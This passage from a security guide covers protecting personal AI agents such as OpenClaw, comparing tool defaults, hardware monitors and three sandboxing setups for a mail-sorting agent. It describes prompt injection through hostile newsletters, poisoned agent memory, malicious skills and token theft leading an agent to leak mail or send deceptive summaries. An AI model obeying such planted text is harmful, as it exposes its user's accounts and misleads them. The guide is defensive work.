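1. Disconnect the agent's machine, and keep a copy of its workspace and logs for investigation.
2. Revoke its tokens at every service, and remove any unfamiliar apps that the account has approved.
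3. Rebuild the machine from a clean image.
4. Check the saved notes for planted instructions before restoring them.
5. Issue new credentials.

Stolen tokens keep working if the user rebuilds without revoking them, but if the user only revokes them, a changed configuration or a malicious skill can take the new ones. IMDA adds that recovery may also have to cover cloud storage, databases and other services the agent could change.

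Regularly reinstalling the agent, which Microsoft recommends even when there is no sign of compromise, limits how long an unnoticed change can last. But restoring the agent's memory each time also restores any text an attacker planted there, and without that memory the agent has to relearn the user's preferences.

### What the new tools turn on by default

Several of these protections now come ready-made, so users no longer have to assemble everything themselves. The table gives the most recent status in the sources for each.

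| Tool | On by default | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Pairing codes for unknown senders of direct messages; login to the Gateway | Sandbox, command approvals, secret proxy, routing through a filtering proxy |
| OpenShell 0.1.7, November | Sandbox; placeholders bound to destinations; a gateway that won't start without authentication | Network rules from credential profiles; placeholders in the body of a request |
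| NemoClaw, October | Limits on network, files, processes and access to models | Approving new destinations; relaxing any limit |
| DefenseClaw, as launched in March | Scans before installation; inspection of messages; logging | Entries on the lists of blocked and allowed tools |
| OpenClaw Enterprise, September pilot version | Separation between users; auditing | Choice of model, runtime and sandbox |

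OpenShell is developing quickly. According to the Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, gateway authentication became mandatory in version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, and version 0.1.7 followed a week later. An older installation may therefore lack a protection that users would expect from the current documentation.

NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* explains the risk of relaxing each of NemoClaw's limits. NemoClaw fixes some limits when it creates the sandbox, and the user can change others while the sandbox is running. NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March as an early preview, and a notice reproduced by the blogger yisusvii described it as not ready for production. By the end of October, it also supported two other runtimes, Hermes Agent and LangChain Deep Agents, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's NemoClaw Blueprints Support Three AI Agent Harnesses* (2026).

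In October NVIDIA added a hardware version of these controls. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate NVIDIA processor, which should make it harder for the agent to interfere. NVIDIA says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary, and that a partner's product can revoke an agent's access within seconds. The article reports no test of either claim. NVIDIA also acknowledges that "policy can still be wrong". If the boundary allowed the mail sorter to send mail, for example, a fast response wouldn't help with the newsletter attack.

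DefenseClaw is a free Cisco program that runs on top of OpenShell. It scans skills and other add-ons before installation, and it also scans the code that the agent writes. While the agent runs, DefenseClaw inspects its messages and sends a record of everything to Splunk, a monitoring product that Cisco owns. When the user blocks a skill, DefenseClaw removes its permissions and isolates its files. Cisco says a block takes effect in under two seconds and that "nothing bypasses the admission gate", but its launch post includes no attack tests or false-alarm rates. Scanners of this kind have missed many malicious skills in independent tests, so the scan before installation is less certain to catch them than Cisco's claim suggests.

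OpenClaw's roadmap is unusually clear about the limits of its tools. A library called fs-safe keeps OpenClaw's file operations inside the intended folder, but the developers stress that it isn't a sandbox, because a plugin that can run commands can still reach other files. They also check code changes against 148 rules drawn from earlier flaws and reports, to keep old mistakes from returning. These checks should reduce software flaws, but they don't prevent a model from acting on malicious content in a newsletter it reads.

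OpenClaw Enterprise is the most ambitious of these projects and the least finished. Lin describes hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, detailed permissions, and reviews by language models. Lin announced the platform in September, with version 1.0 due later in 2026 and a design showing how the protections work together still to come. The announcement quotes an enthusiastic OpenAI engineer, one of the project's own developers, whose team's agent finds and repairs faulty code. This testimonial is good evidence that the agent is useful, but it is not a security test.

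### Three ways to run the mail sorter

Suppose the user's Gmail account holds 18,000 messages, and the agent's token lets it read and send mail. In the first configuration, OpenClaw runs on the user's everyday computer with default settings. In the second, the user moves it to a virtual machine but keeps the same token.

In the third, the agent also gets a mailbox of its own. A filter in the user's Gmail account forwards 20 newsletters a day to it, and the new mailbox deletes them after 30 days, so it never holds more than about

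20 × 30 = 600 messages

or 3.3% of the original number. The agent's token stays outside the sandbox, and the proxy refuses requests to send mail.

| What an attacker can reach | Everyday computer | Virtual machine, same token | Virtual machine, own mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other files and logins on the user's computer | Yes | Only after an escape | Only after an escape |
| Stored mail | 18,000 messages | 18,000 messages | About 600 newsletters |
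| Password resets for the user's accounts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email in the user's name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use of the mail token from another computer | Yes | Yes | No, unless the gateway is compromised |

The second configuration protects everything on the computer but not the mailbox, so the password-reset attack still works as before. For many people, the mailbox is the most valuable thing the agent can reach. The configuration is still worthwhile because an infostealer on an everyday computer could take dozens of other logins.

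The third configuration removes the most serious consequences without making the model harder to deceive. A hostile newsletter can still plant a false rule in the agent's notes or put a fake security warning in the morning summary, which the user may trust because it comes from their own assistant. The agent could also send the newsletters to a stranger over the chat service, although most aren't secret.

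This protection makes the agent much less useful. The original task was to delete newsletters, draft replies and send a summary of the inbox. An ordinary Gmail filter can move the newsletters out of the way, and the agent can summarise them. It can't draft a reply to a colleague, because it never sees the colleague's message. Giving it access to the real mailbox while blocking requests to send mail would let it draft replies, but an injected instruction could then again make it read any of the 18,000 messages and leak their contents through the chat service.

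Zavodchik and Ganor present two views of this trade-off between safety and usefulness. On the pessimistic view, limiting an agent's autonomy defeats its purpose, so nobody can really secure such an agent. On the pragmatic view, users accept less autonomy in exchange for less risk, since "not every task requires unrestricted capability". The measurements support the pragmatic view, although some designs make the agent noticeably less useful. The SeClaw runtime resisted poisoning but prevented many legitimate tasks from being completed, while the S2 guard prevented only one.

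The right balance also varies by task for the same user. The Cisco employee who announced DefenseClaw runs OpenClaw at home for the whole family. It checks the school lunch menu every morning, follows the children's tennis draws, and connects to email, calendar and Discord. The employee calls it indispensable and is "terrified" of how exposed it could be. The lunch menu and tennis draws probably need no access to private mail, so a separate agent without the family's accounts could handle both with almost no loss. Only the agent that works with the email and calendar has to carry the larger risk, and it most needs narrow permissions, approval before it sends anything, and an owner who knows how to revoke its tokens.
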